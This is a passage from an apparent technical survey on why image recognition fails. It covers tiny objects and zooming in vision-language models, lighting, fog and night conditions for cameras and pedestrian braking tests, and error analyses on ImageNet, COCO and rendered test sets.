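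Shi and colleagues describe the effect by counting how many tokens an object spans along one side. In their example, an architectural drawing measures 11,236 by 7,698 pixels and its symbols are 74 pixels wide. For a model limited to 2,500 tokens, the drawing is shrunk until each symbol is about 13 pixels wide, or 0.4 of a token. The number of tokens needed grows with the square of the enlargement, so making each symbol 1.5 tokens wide takes at least about 35,000 tokens for the whole drawing.

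Extra tokens do not help if the model has too much to search at once. When Shi and colleagues packed eight enlarged tiles into a single request, GPT-5.6 found 47% of the symbols, compared with 77% at the same scale before packing. In five of ten combinations of model and data, their method of splitting the image into separate, overlapping views significantly raised the share of targets found, in the best case from 62% to 90%.

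Vohra and Xu (2026), in *Know When to Zoom*, measured how small a detail current services can handle. They printed five-character codes on plain backgrounds and recorded the letter height at which a model read half of the codes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed letters about 4 pixels tall on an image 1,024 pixels wide but 12 pixels tall on one 8,000 pixels wide, because the service shrinks the larger image. A car 20 pixels wide in an 8,000-pixel-wide photograph is only about 6 pixels wide when it reaches the model.

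They then tested several ways of asking 601 multiple-choice questions about small things in large photographs. Some requests contained the whole photograph, and others contained an overview with four or nine tiles. In a two-step zoom, the model first named the region it needed and then received a crop of it from the original. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Whole photograph | Up to nine tiles | Two-step zoom |
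|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 59.2 | 73.7 | 73.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 72.4 | 83.5 | 81.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 68.1 | 80.5 | 83.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.7 | 83.7 | 82.2 |

GPT-6.1 Sol's first score was low mostly because the service rejected 215 of the photographs as too large. The model scored 79.0% on the photographs the service accepted. The two-step zoom used about 40% as many image tokens as the tiles. All the models ran with little reasoning, and none was its maker's strongest, so the scores are not the best that current systems can achieve.

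Some models were more likely than others to express uncertainty when they missed a detail. On questions that a model got right with tiles but wrong with the whole photograph, Vohra and Xu found that Gemini models gave a confident wrong answer 43 to 48% of the time and Claude models 5 to 9%. A program could therefore send Claude the whole photograph and add tiles only when its reply was unsure. This came within 1.4 points of always tiling and used about two thirds of the tokens.

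Training a model to zoom can make up for a difference in model size. *ZoomLynx* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights to crop and enlarge parts of the picture up to three times. The model scored 94.8% on V\*Bench, a set of questions about small objects, and beat GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had to answer without zooming. Its training included examples in which the first crop missed the target and a stronger model corrected the search.

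Zooming is less effective when the picture is full of similar objects. *Four Tokens to Find Waldo* (2026) describes a test in which models look for a cartoon figure in a crowd, where the figure usually fills no more than 0.1% of the picture. Claude Opus 4.8, which zoomed automatically, found it 37.7% of the time, and two open models without zooming never found it. In a picture of 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, 0.1% is still a square about 110 pixels wide, so the difficulty comes more from shrinking the picture and from the look-alikes than from a lack of detail in the original.

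### Lost pixels or unused pixels

Zooming in may help a model by supplying pixels it lacked, but it also spreads the object over more tokens. Vohra and Xu found signs that using more tokens matters. Claude received 304 of the 601 photographs at full size, so splitting them into tiles could not restore lost pixels, but it still raised accuracy on them by 12.2 points for Haiku and 5.3 for Sonnet.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, separated the two effects in three open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They collected questions that a model got wrong on a shrunken picture but right when it also received the relevant region from the original. They then replaced that region with an enlarged copy from the shrunken picture, which added tokens but no new information.

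Even when the shrunken picture had only a seventeenth of the original pixels, the enlarged copy corrected 47 to 73% of the errors, compared with 1 to 3% for enlarging a random region. With the best enlargement for each case, 68 to 94% of the errors could be corrected without new pixels. In most of these errors, therefore, the model already had the information it needed but failed to use it. Errors on text required new pixels more often than errors on objects, presumably because losing a few pixels can make one letter look like another.

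Ge and colleagues made the experiment easier for the models by telling them where to look. When the models had to choose the region themselves from the heavily shrunken picture, their boxes covered the target for only 19 to 62% of the questions. A system may therefore fail to find a detail that it could have read.

*ZoomGain* (2026) also found that supplying the right region raised four models' scores by 44 to 48 points, although its questions came from a search for cases in which zooming helps. *Zooming without Zooming* (2026) trained models on questions that stronger models had written and answered from close-up crops. The trained models then answered from the whole picture, often better than models that zoom, which is further evidence that part of the weakness comes from training.

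### Objects too large for the frame

An object can also be too close. With the same focal length of 1,200 pixels, a bus 10 metres long and 5 metres away would be 2,400 pixels wide, so a sensor 1,920 pixels wide would show only 8 metres of it. The edge of the frame hides the rest like an occluder, but adds no misleading features. If the visible part is a plain white panel, nothing in it distinguishes a bus from a van.

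Most close views contain more than that, and networks are trained on some similar images, since random training crops often show only part of an object. The high AP for large objects on COCO is only indirect evidence that detectors work on close views, because it combines objects cut off by the frame with fully visible ones.

Remedies for small objects can make large ones harder to recognise. A tile that makes a distant pedestrian large enough to see clearly may show only the side of a nearby lorry, which is one reason to send an overview along with the tiles. Too much enlargement can also make the remedy less effective. When Ge and colleagues increased the magnification of text from 8 to 32 times, the share of the models' errors that the enlarged copies corrected fell by 16 to 18 percentage points.

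## How do light and weather cause recognition errors?

A camera measures only how much light reaches each pixel, which depends on the lighting and the air as well as on the object. In poor light or fog, each pixel carries less information about the object, and a distant object also covers few pixels.

### From light to pixel value

A surface reflects some of the light that falls on it, and the lens passes some of that reflected light to the sensor. Each pixel of the sensor collects photons, the particles of light, during the exposure. The camera then converts each pixel's count into a whole number from 0 to 255.

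Take a camera that records one unit for every 100 photons, in a street where a perfectly white surface would send 20,000 photons to a pixel. A grey coat that reflects half the light sends 10,000, which gives a value of 100. A shirt that reflects 80% gives 160, and asphalt that reflects 10% gives 20. (Real cameras also brighten the darker tones, which this example leaves out.)

| | Coat | Shirt | Asphalt |
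|---|---|---|---|
| Normal light | 100 | 160 | 20 |
| Half the light | 50 | 80 | 10 |
| Four times the light | 255 | 255 | 80 |
| A hundredth of the light | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Doubling the values in the second row restores the first row exactly. In the third row, the coat and shirt should have values of 400 and 640, but the camera cannot record more than 255, so it records both as 255, an error called clipping. Dividing by four then gives 64 for both, so the edge between coat and shirt is lost and no correction can recover it. In the last row, rounding has removed most of the differences.

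A camera can avoid that rounding by amplifying the signal before converting it, but amplification does not remove noise. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel's count varies by about the square root of its average. The coat's 10,000 photons vary by about 100, a signal-to-noise ratio of 100. At a hundredth of the light, its 100 photons vary by about 10, and the ratio falls to 10. After amplification, the coat's pixel values still average 100, but they typically vary by about 10 units instead of 1. The camera's electronics add further noise, which matters most in the darkest areas.

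Averaging a block of 10 by 10 pixels combines 10,000 photons again and brings the ratio back to 100, but it erases any detail smaller than the block. A nearby lorry remains recognisable, but a person 20 pixels tall shrinks to two blocks tall. A longer exposure also collects more photons, but it blurs movement. In a camera with a focal length of 1,200 pixels, the image of a person walking across the road 20 metres away moves about 90 pixels a second. Lengthening the exposure from a thousandth to a tenth of a second increases the blur from 0.09 to 9 pixels.

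Distance makes recognition errors more likely on a road lit only by headlights. A pedestrian twice as far away receives a quarter as much light and covers a quarter as many pixels, so the camera collects about a sixteenth as many photons from them.

### Shadows, glare and tunnels

Uneven light is harder to correct than general dimness. In the example above, a shirt in shade that receives 62.5% of the full light has a value of 100, the same as the coat in full light. Uneven light can therefore hide the edge between two surfaces or make the edge of a shadow look like the edge of an object.

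Glare occurs when bright light scatters inside the lens or on a dirty windscreen and raises the values of many pixels at once. If it adds 150 units, a coat rises from 100 to 250 and the asphalt behind it from 20 to 170, so the coat is about 1.5 times as bright as the road instead of five times. A brighter shirt clips, meaning its pixels reach the highest value the camera can record. Software can subtract the added light where nothing has clipped, but the noise from the extra photons remains. US regulators have investigated how Tesla's driver-assistance system copes with glare and fog.

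Reflections make objects appear where they are not. A wet road mirrors headlights, and a shop window can show a person standing behind the camera.

When a car leaves a tunnel, its camera's exposure is still set for the dark interior. Daylight may be 100 times as bright, so everything outside clips to white until the exposure adjusts. If the adjustment takes half a second, a car at 90 km/h travels 12.5 metres in that time.

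### Fog, rain and snow

Fog scatters light away from its path between the object and the camera, and scatters other light into that path. The standard model, named after Koschmieder, is

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = e^(−βd).

Here I is the recorded value, J is the value the object would have in clear air, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t, the share of the object's light that gets through, depends on the distance d and the density of the fog, β. With β = 0.03 per metre, which corresponds to a visibility of about 100 metres, t at 50 metres is e^(−1.5), or 22%.

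If a coat has a brightness value of 40, the wall behind it 120 and the fog 200, a camera 50 metres away records about 164 for the coat and 182 for the wall, which reduces the difference from 80 to 18. At 100 metres the difference is 4, and at 150 metres it is less than one unit, so rounding can erase it. Given the fog's brightness and the fraction of the scene's light that reaches the camera, software can calculate the original values. At 50 metres this restores the contrast but also multiplies the noise by 4.5, and at 150 metres it multiplies the noise by 90.

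Falling rain and snow partly block the camera's view of an object. Drops on the lens or windscreen bend the light, and settled snow covers parts of objects and the road.

### Early tests: faces and corrupted photographs

In 1997, Moses, Adini and Ullman followed up their 1994 finding that a change in lighting alters a face's image more than a change of identity does. The new study used pictures of 25 men, each lit once from the left and once from the right. Comparing raw pixels missed all 25 men, meaning that each man's two pictures differed more from each other than one of them did from a picture of another man in the same light.

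The researchers then tried 107 ways of processing the pictures, such as reducing them to edges. Most missed more than half of the faces, and the best missed 20%. People did much better under the same conditions, so the pictures contained enough information. Moses and Ullman had also shown mathematically that no function of an image can be independent of lighting for every possible object. A pixel value of 100 may come from a coat in the sun or a shirt in the shade, and telling which requires some knowledge of coats, shirts and shadows.

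*From Few to Many* describes a face recognition method that represented each person by an approximation of all the images their face could produce under different lighting. The paper reports almost no errors on 4,050 pictures of ten people, except under the most extreme lighting directions.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) extended such tests to ordinary objects. Its test set, ImageNet-C, applies 15 kinds of computer-generated damage to ImageNet's validation pictures, each at five levels of severity. Three are kinds of noise, including photon noise, and four are kinds of blur. The weather group contains snow, frost, fog and changed brightness, and the digital group contains changed contrast, stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

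They divided each network's errors by those of AlexNet. On undamaged pictures, ResNet-50 made 55% as many errors as AlexNet. The figure was almost the same for changed brightness, at 57%, but it was 66% for fog, 78% for snow and 82% for photon noise. Progress on clean photographs had carried over almost fully to changes in brightness and much less to noise. (Brightness also has a low error ratio in the annotated set ImageNet-X.)

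ImageNet-C is a limited guide to real weather. Its fog is a random cloud pattern that does not thicken with distance as real fog does. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes another objection, that such tests underestimate robustness in many uses because they don't let the network adapt to damaged pictures it has already seen. A car in fog records thousands of foggy frames in a row, and its software could adjust to them.

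### Detectors trained on clear days

Tests on real roads give a different ranking of conditions. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on 12,424 pictures taken on clear days and tested them in bad weather and at night. The first column of figures gives AP on clear days at an IoU threshold of 0.5, averaged over cars, buses, trucks and people. The other columns give the percentage of that score lost in each condition.

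| Detector | AP, clear day | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11m | 68.2 | 0.0 | 24.1 | 24.4 | 53.6 |
| YOLOv8m | 67.0 | 0.2 | 24.6 | 23.3 | 52.8 |
| YOLOv8n | 60.2 | 0.0 | 29.4 | 23.5 | 57.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 55.9 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 | 50.4 |
| DETR | 28.0 | 3.0 | 35.4 | 24.4 | 62.9 |

Every detector did worst at night, but the percentages also reflect differences in cameras, streets and vehicles, because the clear pictures came from BDD100K, an American collection, and the others from ACDC, a Swiss one. The near-zero loss in fog does not show that fog is harmless, because the foggy scenes may have been easier in other ways. Objects close to the camera also keep most of their contrast in fog. With β = 0.03, 74% of the light from an object 10 metres away still reaches the camera.

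The night averages also give each class equal weight, although the pictures contain 2,000 cars and only 22 trucks. YOLO11m lost 91% of its AP for trucks and 78% for buses, but 35% for people and 22% for cars. The figures for people and cars are much more reliable, since the night pictures contain 829 people but only 57 buses.

YOLO11m's errors with people at night were mostly misses. It found 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night, while the share of its "person" detections that were correct barely changed, from 75% to 74%. It may have detected some of the missed people, but with too little confidence for the detections to count. Lowering a detector's confidence threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 at night, for example, would recover some people but also cause more false alarms. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates how many misses a separate threshold for each kind of weather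 can recover. It notes that most studies report AP, which does not show how a detector performs at the threshold a vehicle would use.

Such an adjustment is safer if a detector's confidence still matches its accuracy in bad conditions. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between a detector's confidence and the share of its detections that were right. DETR's gap grew from 44 percentage points on clear days to 58 at night, while the YOLO detectors' gaps stayed below 3 points in all conditions.

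Test sets of real bad-weather photographs are small. Foggy Driving, for example, has 101 images. Researchers therefore often add artificial fog to clear photographs, as in Foggy Cityscapes, which uses Koschmieder's model and estimated distances. Comparing the same scene with and without fog isolates the fog's effect, but the artificial fog is only as realistic as the model and the distance estimates.

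### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

In 2022, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, introduced a night test of automatic braking for pedestrians. Four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, and more than half earned the lowest rating or no credit, according to *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022). Track tests like this one measure whether a car stops, so a failure may come from its sensors, its recognition software or its rules for braking.

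In night tests by AAA (2025), an American motoring association, cars avoided a pedestrian dummy in 60% of runs, up from none in 2019. The newer figure comes from only four sedans, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Pedestrian safety tech improving, but still inconsistent at night, AAA finds*. By March 2026, IIHS (2026) had given 45 models its highest award, which requires a "good" rating for avoiding pedestrians.

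More light does not always help. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes tests in which three 2023 cars approached an adult dummy at 25 mph (40 km/h) with low beams on. The table gives the average percentage reduction in speed, where 100 means the car stopped before reaching the dummy. Lux is a unit of illumination, and the recommended US level for a crosswalk is 20 lux.

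| Car and street lighting | Black clothing | White clothing | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V, none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Honda CR-V, 20 lux | 39 | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5, none | 30 | 38 | 53 | 0 |
| Mazda CX-5, 20 lux | 84 | 32 | 62 | 0 |
| Subaru Forester, none or 20 lux | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Street lighting helped the Honda and the Mazda respond to a dummy in black clothing, so darkness had probably hidden information their systems needed. But neither car slowed for a dummy with reflective strips on its arms and legs, even with street lighting. The strips reflect a lot of light back to the car, which may have overexposed parts of the image, or they may have made the dummy look unlike any person in the training data. IIHS could not establish the cause. The Subaru stopped in the same conditions, so a production car could get enough information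 to avoid the crash.

Other models have this problem too. AAA found that high-visibility clothing at night improved the response of some cars and made others miss the dummy completely. In October 2026, Autohaus' *ADAC testet Notbremsassistenten* reported that a German motoring club's test of six current cars also found problems with reflective clothing in the dark.

IIHS research has found that pedestrian braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads. A new US standard will require cars to detect pedestrians in darkness as well as daylight, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins. But in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed moving the deadline for major carmakers from 2029 to 2031. One reason, it said in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking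 Mandate by Two Years*, was that 2025 models had struggled to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. NHTSA also asked for data on false braking, which limits how far carmakers can lower the detection threshold.

### Better use of the same picture

Training on degraded images can teach a network to use the information that remains in a dark or foggy picture. In *Better Models Through Worse Images*, Parde, Zhao and Tong (2026) trained two older networks, AlexNet and VGG-19, on pictures with blur, noise or simulated bad weather. They measured how much blur or noise each network could tolerate. Training on blur helped with both, while training on noise helped greatly with noise and a little with blur. Training on snow, fog and rain helped noticeably less.

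Parde and colleagues suggest that the severity of the damage matters more than its realism, because networks trained on mild noise gained about as little as those trained on weather. Their test measured tolerance of blur and noise, so weather training may still help on the road. Hendrycks and Dietterich cite earlier work in which training on one type of blur did not prepare a network for others, so a developer cannot count on training with one kind of damage to prepare a network for the rest.

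Image enhancement brightens a dark picture, smooths its noise or removes fog before recognition. Because it works from the same pixels, it cannot recover information about the scene that the camera failed to record. It can still help a network trained on clear pictures by making a dark picture look more like them. An enhancer that has learned what streets usually look like may also fill a dark area with plausible detail, which can hide a person or add one who wasn't there. Combining several frames does add information about the scene, because each frame records new photons.

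### Light and sensors that restore information

In the dark, headlights give a camera more information by putting more light on the object. When IIHS switched from low to high beams on an unlit road, without any change to the cars' software, the Honda's average speed reduction for a dummy in black rose from 0 to 40%, and the Mazda's from 30 to 68%.

A high-dynamic-range camera combines short and long exposures, or pixels of different sensitivity. In the example with four times the normal light, cutting the exposure to a quarter returns the coat and shirt to 100 and 160, while a longer exposure records the shadows. This prevents much of the clipping at a tunnel exit. The camera can't recover light that never reached the lens, and objects that move between exposures may leave double edges.

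Radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, so it works in darkness. Its waves are millimetres long, far larger than fog droplets, so they pass through fog with little loss. Radar measures distance and speed well, but it usually captures an object's shape too coarsely for the object to be identified reliably.

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and gives a much finer outline. It also works at night, but its light must cross the fog twice. If fog scatters the laser as strongly as visible light, a transmission of 22% each way leaves about 5% of the signal from an object 50 metres away, before any loss from distance itself.

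Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so a warm person stands out against a cold road without any lighting. The contrast fades on a hot day, when the road may be as warm as the person. Dense fog also weakens the signal.

A system that combines sensors has to learn how much weight to give each one in different conditions. If its training data come mostly from clear days, when the camera is usually right, the system may learn to give the radar too little weight in fog.

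## Which of these factors causes the most errors?

How much a factor matters depends on how often it occurs and how much it raises the error rate. Strong backlight might triple a classifier's error rate and still account for few of its errors, because few photographs have it. A factor's error ratio is the error rate on images that show it divided by the error rate on all images. Multiplying this ratio by the fraction of images that show the factor gives its share of all errors.

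Suppose a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 pictures. Fifty of the 1,000 are dark, and it mislabels 15 of those. Its error rate is 30% on dark pictures and 10% overall, so the error ratio is 3. Multiplying that by the frequency of dark pictures, 5%, gives their share of the errors, 15%. But darkness probably doesn't cause all 15 errors. The classifier mislabels 85 of the other 950 pictures, or 8.9%, so it would probably mislabel four or five of the dark ones even in good light. Making dark pictures as easy as the rest would remove only about 10 of the 100 errors.

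### Sixteen factors in ImageNet

ImageNet's labels don't record whether a picture is dark or its object is partly hidden. *ImageNet-X* (Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2022) added this information for all 50,000 validation images and 12,000 training images. An annotator compared each picture with three typical pictures of the same class, called prototypes, and ticked which of 16 factors made it different. For a picture of a cow in shallow water at a beach, the annotator ticked six: pose, background, colour, small size, partial view (the frame cuts the object off) and object blocking (another object hides part of it).

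Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the pictures and background for 71%, because two photographs seldom share either. To find the main difference, the researchers also asked them for a short description and used a language model to pick the ticked factor closest to it. This gave 46,027 pictures a single main factor. The table shows the counts for ten of the factors.

| Factor | Pictures with the factor ticked | Pictures with it as main factor |
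|---|---|---|
| Pose | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Pattern | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Smaller | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Subcategory (an unusual type or breed) | 3,606 | 586 |
| Texture (such as a shorn sheep) | 878 | 283 |
| Darker | 515 | 123 |
| Object blocking | 219 | 80 |
| Multiple objects | 1,837 | 41 |

The other six are shape, partial view, larger, brighter, style (such as a sketch) and person blocking, in which a person hides part of the object.

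Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found much the same weaknesses in 2,200 networks, whatever their design or training method. In a comparison of 209 of them, accuracy was low for subcategory, texture, object blocking, multiple objects and shape. The networks did well on pose, pattern, background, colour and partial view, and on pictures that were larger, brighter or darker than the prototypes. A network's overall accuracy predicted its accuracy on each factor well.

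The good results for pose don't mean that unusual views are easy, because few pictures in this set show anything like the overturned buses that Inception-v3 misclassified in rendered tests. Even a dog that faces left instead of right, or is in another part of the frame, counts as differing in pose.

Only one person annotated each picture, so we can't tell how often a second person would have disagreed. The annotations describe how each picture differs from a prototype, and the prototypes were the pictures that one network, a ResNet-50, had labelled correctly with the most confidence. But the 115 networks that were more accurate than ResNet-50 labelled 99.4% of the prototypes correctly on average. All the networks date from 2022 or earlier.

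### How much of the error is due to occlusion?

One of the networks, a vision transformer, had an accuracy of 84%. Its error ratios were highest for texture, occlusion and subcategory, all between 2.02 and 2.11. The ratio for occlusion was 2.06, so the network would mislabel 33% of the pictures in which an object blocks the view, compared with 16% of all pictures. But occlusion is the main factor in only 80 of the 46,027 pictures, or 0.17%, so it accounts for about 0.4% of the network's errors.

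Occlusion is far more common in street scenes than in ImageNet. If 30% of the objects in a street scene were partly hidden, and the network kept the same error rates of 33% for those and 16% for the rest, then among 1,000 objects it would mislabel 99 of the 300 partly hidden ones and 112 of the 700 others. Occlusion's share of the errors would be 99/211, or 47%, more than a hundred times its share in ImageNet.

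Multiplying the new frequency by the old error ratio would give 62%, which is too high. The extra hidden objects raise the overall error rate from 16% to 21%, so the error ratio falls from 2.06 to about 1.56. An error ratio measured on one set of pictures is therefore not valid for another, although the error rates may be, provided the hidden objects are about as hard to recognise in both sets.

The 30% is an assumption, and detectors can have a larger gap between their error rates on visible and occluded objects than this classifier does. On KITTI, YOLOv8x misses 3% of fully visible pedestrians and 27% of largely occluded ones. At those rates, the occluded pedestrians would account for half of all misses even if they were only a tenth of the total and the rest were fully visible.

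The 33% is also uncertain because it comes from only 80 pictures. The 95% margin of error for an error rate p measured on n pictures is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which is 10 percentage points here. The true rate could therefore be from 23% to 43%, and the error ratio from about 1.4 to 2.7. For pose, with 15,031 pictures, the margin is less than one percentage point. Choosing the worst of 16 factors adds to the uncertainty, because a small group can come out worst by chance.

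Such results can be unstable. Darkness, for example, was among the factors that the 209 networks handled well, but it was among the weaknesses of ResNet-50 and the vision transformer in a closer analysis. Darkness is the main factor in only 123 pictures.

Pose, background, colour or pattern is the main factor in 91% of the pictures. Even if each of the other twelve factors had an error ratio of 2.11, making the remaining 9% of pictures as easy as the rest would remove only about 11% of the transformer's errors. Most of its errors on ImageNet must therefore come from pictures that differ from the prototypes in ordinary ways. Some of these errors probably involve fine distinctions, such as those between breeds of dog, and some come from wrong labels.

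### Label errors and side effects of augmentation

Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also compared ImageNet's original labels with corrected ones from an earlier project. The original labels were least accurate for the factors on which the networks did worst. These label errors could inflate the error ratios. Suppose the labels are wrong for 10% of the pictures with several objects but only 3% of all pictures. A network that always named the right object would then have an error ratio of 3.3 for multiple objects. The same pictures may also be hard for both annotators and networks, and we can't tell from the overlap which explanation is right.

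The researchers then trained ResNet-50 repeatedly, changing only the random starting point and the strength of one kind of data augmentation at a time. Each kind lowered the error ratios of some factors and raised those of others:

- Random cropping helped with pose, partial views and pattern, but made the ratios for subcategory and small objects worse.
- Random changes of colour helped with colour, brightness and large objects, but made the ratio for pose worse.
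- Blurring helped with texture and subcategory, but also made the ratio for pose worse.

They describe the increases as a loss of robustness, but some of the rise may only reflect a fall in other errors. If a network makes 1,000 errors, 300 of them on pictures that differ in pose, and blurring removes 50 of the other errors, pose's share rises from 30% to 31.6% even though the network makes no new errors. An error ratio only compares a factor with the average, so a developer who wants to know whether augmentation has harmed recognition of unusual poses needs the error rate for those poses.

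### Newer networks

The same problem affects comparisons between networks. In *ConvNet vs Transformer, Supervised vs CLIP*, Vishniakov, Shen and Liu (2023) computed error ratios for a ConvNeXt and a ViT trained on labelled images, and for a CLIP version of each. They counted a picture under every factor an annotator had ticked, not just its main factor, so their groups were larger. All four networks had high ratios for small objects, object blocking, person blocking, shape, subcategory and texture, and the highest was for texture. This list resembles the earlier one, so newer designs had not removed these weaknesses.

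CLIP models had lower error ratios than the others, and Vishniakov and colleagues concluded that they make fewer mistakes relative to their ImageNet accuracy, which was much lower. In the table, multiplying each network's overall error rate by its average error ratio gives its average error rate on the 16 factors.

| Network | Overall error (%) | Average error ratio | Average error on the factors (%) |
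|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labels | 14.5 | 1.45 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B, CLIP | 33.0 | 1.19 | 39.3 |
| ViT-L, CLIP, more training data | 25.2 | 1.33 | 33.5 |

The smaller CLIP model has the lowest ratio and the most errors. The larger one has a higher ratio but makes fewer errors on pictures with these factors. A network with an overall error rate of 33% can't have a ratio above about 3, because its error rate on pictures with a given factor can't exceed 100%. A network with an overall error rate of 14.5% could reach 6.9. Weaker networks therefore tend to look more robust by this measure.

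*Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 21 vision-language models, which answer in words. It asked them to name objects from 90 classes while varying each object's position, size, orientation and surroundings. GPT-4o, the best overall, scored between 26.7% and 31.9% on the four factors and did worst when the surroundings changed. Such low scores on all four factors suggest that the artificial pictures or the form of the test was hard in itself, so the small differences between factors are weak evidence about photographs.

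Fan and colleagues also scored how consistent each model's performance and answers were when a factor changed. Phi-3-Vision got a perfect 100 for orientation while naming only 1.8% of the objects correctly, which is possible because a model that is wrong at every angle still counts as consistent.

### What costs detectors most

For detectors, *Diagnosing Error in Object Detectors* (Hoiem, Chodpathumwan and Dai, 2012) most clearly separates how severe a factor's effect is from how often the factor occurs. Hoiem and his colleagues labelled objects of seven kinds in PASCAL VOC, a set of ordinary photographs, by size, occlusion, viewpoint and other properties. They define a detector's sensitivity to a property as the gap between its scores on the easiest and hardest groups, and the property's impact as the gap between its scores on the easiest group and on all objects. Impact is therefore how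 much the detector would gain if every object were as easy as those in the easiest group.

Ordinary AP would have distorted this comparison because it depends on how many objects a group contains. If a detector finds half the objects and raises 50 false alarms, its precision is 91% (500/550) for a group of 1,000 objects but 50% (50/100) for a group of 100. Hoiem and colleagues therefore calculated precision as if every group had the same number of objects. The table gives the scores, in points, for one version of the deformable part model, which scored 27.7 on all objects.

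| Property | Hardest group | Easiest group | Sensitivity | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 6.0 | 44.5 | 38.5 | 16.8 |
| Ratio of width to height | 12.1 | 43.5 | 31.4 | 15.8 |
| Viewpoint | 11.0 | 37.5 | 26.5 | 9.8 |
| Which parts are visible | 8.2 | 36.2 | 28.0 | 8.5 |
| Occlusion | 10.3 | 32.3 | 22.0 | 4.6 |
| Cut off by the frame | 20.1 | 32.3 | 12.2 | 4.6 |

Heavy occlusion cut the score by two thirds, but heavily occluded objects were uncommon, so removing the difficulty would have raised the score by less than 5 points. Object size had more than three times the impact. A second detector of a different design gave similar results, with impacts of about 5 points for occlusion and 19 for size.

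The detectors missed 30 to 40% of the objects entirely, including nearly all of the very smallest, but even knowing an object's size removed only 20% of the uncertainty about whether a detector would find it. Occlusion lowered the detectors' confidence but did not make them more likely to miss an object entirely.

These detectors predate the neural networks that replaced them, so their scores don't indicate current accuracy. But the pattern for size still appears in current detectors' scores on COCO.

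Another way to look for the main weakness is to sort a detector's mistakes by kind. *TIDE* (Bolya, Foley and colleagues, 2020) defines six kinds, including missed objects, badly placed boxes, wrong classes and background detected as an object. For each kind, it calculates how many points of AP the detector would gain from correcting only those errors. The table gives the main results for Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, on COCO.

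| IoU threshold | AP | Missed objects | Badly placed boxes | Wrong class | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.7 | 49.7 | 7.0 | 18.1 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 12.0 | 4.9 | 55.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The main weakness of the same detections changes with the threshold in the table. At 0.5, missed objects lower the score most, but at 0.9 the score depends almost entirely on the exact position of the box. The right threshold depends on the use. As Bolya and colleagues point out, a doctor can correct the outline of a tumour that the system has found, while a robot hand needs an accurate position.

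Two detectors with the same error totals can also differ in which object sizes they handle well. HTC and TridentNet lost equal amounts of AP to wrong classes and badly placed boxes, but TridentNet did better on medium-sized objects and HTC did better on large ones.

### Changing one factor at a time

Photographs with one of these factors often have others. A partly hidden bicycle is likely to be in a crowded street, so the error rate for partly hidden bicycles reflects clutter as well as occlusion. Researchers can avoid this problem by using computer graphics to change one factor and keep the rest of the scene the same.

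In *3DB*, Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021) rendered 16 everyday objects in random poses and sizes against 20 photographed surroundings. A ResNet-18 was on average five times as accurate in a factory yard as on a grey pier. The researchers then placed a coffee mug in 408 surroundings. Accuracy was highest against skies, fields and mountains, and lowest indoors and in cities, where mugs are common. The network was less accurate when the surroundings had more edges, so for this object clutter apparently outweighed any help from familiar context.

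The mug is a poor example to generalise from, because the network recognised it only 13.4% of the time even in an easy pose on a plain white background. The texture results cover more objects. When Leclerc and colleagues gave objects the skin of an animal such as a zebra or a crocodile, accuracy fell by 90 to 95% on pictures that the network had got right. Objects such as hammers rarely have these textures in real life, so this factor would cause hardly any errors in use, despite its severe effect.

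To check whether the network also failed on real images, the researchers rebuilt some of the rendered scenes in a room and photographed them. For each object, they chose five scenes that the network had got right and five that it had got wrong. The photographs gave the same result as the renderings in 85% of cases, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

In *PUG*, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) used a video game engine to make 88,328 pictures of objects from 151 ImageNet classes, also changing one factor at a time. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, averaged over all settings of each factor. Turning rotates the object about its vertical axis, and rolling tips it sideways.

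| Network | Turning | Rolling | Size | Texture | Background | Light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 38.0 | 22.9 | 35.7 | 27.0 | 29.5 | 13.6 |
| Swin | 56.9 | 34.2 | 52.9 | 40.1 | 42.0 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 47.5 | 28.5 | 43.1 | 35.0 | 30.9 | 6.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 51.8 | 26.4 | 50.6 | 41.1 | 33.0 | 4.3 |

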